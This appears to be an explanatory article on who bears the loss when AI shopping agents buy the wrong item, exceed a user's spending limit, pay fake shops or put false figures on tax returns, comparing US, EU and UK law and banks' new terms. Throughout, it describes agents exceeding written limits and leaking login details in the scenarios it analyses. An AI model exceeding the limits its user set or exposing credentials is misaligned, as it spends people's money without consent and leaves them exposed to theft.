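The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but a charge isn't unauthorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Apparent authority means the cardholder's behavior gave others good reason to believe the person could use it. A user who tells an agent to pay with a saved card has given it actual authority to buy something, and a shop could reasonably believe that this authority covers the whole order.

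Courts can be strict with people who share an account. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user. The cardholder couldn't claim unauthorized use, even if a third person had made the charges.

### The banks' warning and their new terms

In September 2026, six large banks warned that AI shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards, expose card details, and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*). The banks also expected new privacy risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

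By mid-October, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi were restricting outside AI agents' access to customer accounts. Bank of America planned to keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorizes, as Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

In November, several banks answered that question in their own favor. According to 송, Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's login as approved by the customer, including when the agent

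- misunderstands an instruction,
- does something the customer didn't intend,
- exceeds its limits, or
- leaks the login to someone else, who then uses it.

Citi also accepts no duty to check whether the agent's actions match the customer's instructions. PNC and Citizens took similar positions. Wells Fargo's terms, in effect since November 24, count a payment by a customer's AI agent as authorized even if the customer didn't want it. Citi's own agents don't carry this extra liability, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026).

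These terms may change little when an agent makes a mistake, since the customer would probably be liable anyway. They matter more when a thief uses a leaked login. EFTA voids any agreement in which a consumer waives their rights under the Act, and Citi's terms make an exception where the law requires a different result. A bank that refused to refund a theft because of these terms could therefore lose in court.

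Nobody seems to have tested this yet. According to 송, no US government agency had taken a public position on the terms as of late November. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that in December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the use of agents to lead to litigation.

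The banks have reasonable security concerns, but they also stand to lose money, because agents could move customers' idle cash into accounts that pay interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which most states but not New York have adopted, makes it difficult for a user to argue that they never agreed to buy the wrong cartridge because they never saw the order. Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without review by an individual, which fits a shopping agent well. Its official commentary compares such a program to a tool and generally holds the person using it responsible for the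 results.

Section 10 of UETA lets a person undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it.

The rule was written for someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a website, and it has two gaps for users of AI agents. It covers an error by "the individual", but here the agent made the error. Most checkouts also have a review page, which gives the buyer a chance to correct the order even if the agent misreads the page. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent's error counts as the user's under this section.

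If section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. It usually releases a buyer from their own mistake only if the seller had reason to know about it or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A shop that gets an order for 4,000 cartridges from a home account might have reason to know, but one that gets an order for four wouldn't.

In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), the best-known ruling on a mistake by trading software, Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. It did so because the programmer who had set the prices didn't know that the other side would be mistaken. Those programs followed fixed rules, so the decision is only a rough guide to agents whose choices nobody programmed in advance.

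### Four cases under US law

The table shows how strong the user's claims would be in four cases.

| What the agent does | Claim against the merchant or recipient | Claim against the bank or card issuer | Claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the wrong cartridge | Depends on the returns policy | Weak | Possible, but rarely worth pursuing |
| Pays $140 despite a $45 limit | Depends on the returns policy | Weak, unless the limit was on the card | Stronger, because the limit is in writing |
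| Pays a fake shop | Strong, but the seller may have vanished | Good with a credit card, weak with a bank transfer | Uncertain |
| Puts a false figure on a tax return | None, and the user may owe a penalty | None | Uncertain |

If an agent orders the wrong item and the shop delivers it, the shop hasn't broken the contract. US federal law gives shoppers no general right to return an online purchase, and the card issuer will probably treat the charge as authorized. Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only card provider that offered protection against incorrect purchases by an AI.

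When the agent exceeds the $45 limit, the user can at least prove what they asked for. But the shop never saw the limit, and the bank probably didn't either. At a banking conference in November, panelists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had authorized, since a bank may see only what the agent spent (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

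After the first bad payment, the user should immediately tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Telling only the provider doesn't protect the user against later debit payments. Under the regulation on eCFR, notice counts once the customer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives it. A limit on the card itself gives the user a better claim, because the bank should have declined a payment that exceeded it. A signed mandate would also be evidence of the limit.

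If the model buys from a fake shop, the payment is probably authorized, because the user agreed to pay the seller, even though the seller was lying. With a credit card, the user can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived if they write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act has no equivalent rule for debit cards, so the user depends on the card network's chargeback process, which can take the money back from the merchant.

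The result is different if the fake shop copies the card number and uses it elsewhere. Those charges are unauthorized because the thief obtained the card details by fraud. However, the agents in *ScamWorld* paid dishonest sellers far more often than they gave away card or login details, so most of their mistakes were the kind that leaves users with less protection.

The payment method therefore matters a great deal. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment systems, such as stablecoins, that lack the protections of card networks. If the card saved in the cartridge skill is a credit card, paying with it instead of a stablecoin could decide whether the user gets a refund.

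**The false statement** is the most settled of the four cases. US taxpayers are responsible for the returns they sign, whoever prepared them, and a negligent error can bring a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. In Bunney v. Commissioner (2000), the Tax Court rejected reliance on tax software as an excuse because the result depends on what the user enters. That reasoning is weaker if an agent entered the figure, but the taxpayer could still have read the return before signing it.

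Criminal penalties for false statements generally require that the person knew the statement was false, so users shouldn't face them for an agent's mistake they didn't know about. But if an applicant is denied a visa because of the mistake, the card issuer can at most help with the filing fee.

### What can the user recover from the provider?

Wagman notes that the usual dispute procedures still apply to ChatGPT Wallet but don't clearly establish who pays when the agent chooses badly. OpenAI's general US terms in 2025 limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. A user paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, which would cover a cartridge but not a ruined vacation, and would first have to show that OpenAI was liable.

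Many providers also require arbitration and rule out class actions. Participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium therefore doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims. Product liability law is also a poor fit because it mainly covers injury and property damage, not money spent on the wrong thing.

A claim of deception may be stronger if the provider hid a conflict of interest. Participants suggested that a provider could break consumer protection law if its agent claimed to act for the user but had undisclosed loyalties to someone else. This could become relevant to Muse because Meta plans to charge fees on sales. Wagman said OpenAI wasn't taking a share of Wallet purchases at launch.

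Some providers might have the duties of a bank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a "financial institution" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act includes a company that issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfer services. A provider whose wallet met this definition would have to investigate disputed transfers. But it would only have to refund unauthorized ones, so the user would still have trouble getting money back for a mistaken purchase.

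### EU and UK law

European rules give users more help with wrong items and fake shops. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to pay up to €50, or £35 in the UK, but bears the full loss if they were grossly negligent.

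These laws have no exclusion like the American one for people to whom the customer gave a card. But they require customers to keep their login details safe, so a bank could argue that giving a password to an agent was grossly negligent. No court appears to have settled this.

Most online payments in the EU and UK also require a second check, such as approval in a banking app, tied to the amount and the payee. This gives the user a chance to reject a $140 charge. If they approve it without reading, though, they will find it very hard to claim they didn't consent.

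If the model buys the wrong item, the user often doesn't need to make a payment claim. Shoppers in the EU and UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage. This right would cover the wrong cartridge, but the law excludes hotel bookings for fixed dates and perishable goods such as the 72 unwanted eggs.

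The UK also makes credit card issuers share responsibility for a seller's breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. Since October 2024, payment companies there have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving companies split the cost. The reimbursement rules are written for cases where the criminal deceived the customer, and it is uncertain how they apply if only the agent saw the fake shop.

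Users in Europe don't have an easy claim against the provider. A new EU product liability law, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money wasted on a bad purchase.

### Who should pay?

The banks' new terms rest on the idea that users should pay because they chose to delegate. The best argument for this is that only the user knows what they wanted, how much access they gave and which limits they set. If someone else always paid, users would have less reason to write a price limit into a skill or read a confirmation request. But users can't inspect or retrain the model, and they can't be expected to predict that it will misread a redesigned page. Delegation is also a weak reason to charge them for a hacker's purchases. Citi's exemption for its own agents weakens the argument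 too, because a customer delegates just as much to a bank's agent as to anyone else's.

Making the provider pay would put the cost on the company that can fix the model. Wagman suggests assigning losses to whoever can prevent them most cheaply, and cites the card industry's switch to chips, when card companies made businesses that hadn't adopted the technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. This gave those businesses a strong reason to upgrade. Providers can prevent many model errors, as OpenAI did in tests of its confirmation policy.

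The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent's error. A provider shouldn't have to pay for every purchase a user regrets, and it can't know about a preference the user never mentioned. A provider that has to pay for errors might also ask for approval so often that the agent is no longer useful. But covering the agent's errors could be affordable. In the earlier example, the expected loss was $1.23 on a $200 purchase, or about $61 a year for someone who makes 50 of them, which a provider could add to the subscription price. Some tax-software companies already pay penalties caused by their programs' calculation errors.

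Payment networks could instead spread the loss among everyone who uses them. They already do this for card fraud, where they offer more protection than the law requires and charge merchants fees to fund it. They also have a dispute process, which would help a user with a $40 claim more than a right to sue would. The Consumer Bankers Association favors exploring private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks.

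However, a shop that correctly filled an order would help pay for someone else's faulty model, and would probably pass the cost on to all its customers. Providers would also have less reason to improve their agents unless the network charged them more for agents that made more mistakes. The companies writing private rules may be slow to settle the question because, as Wagman points out, each would prefer that another company paid.

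The most sensible rule probably depends on the type of error. A provider should pay when its agent breaks a written limit or skips a required confirmation, because these failures are fairly easy to prove and the provider can reduce them. The user should usually bear the cost when the agent violates a preference they never expressed, such as not wanting refilled cartridges. Banks should remain responsible for theft, even if the thief got the login from an agent. Card networks could pay the user first and then recover the money from the responsible company, so that small disputes don't have to go to arbitration.
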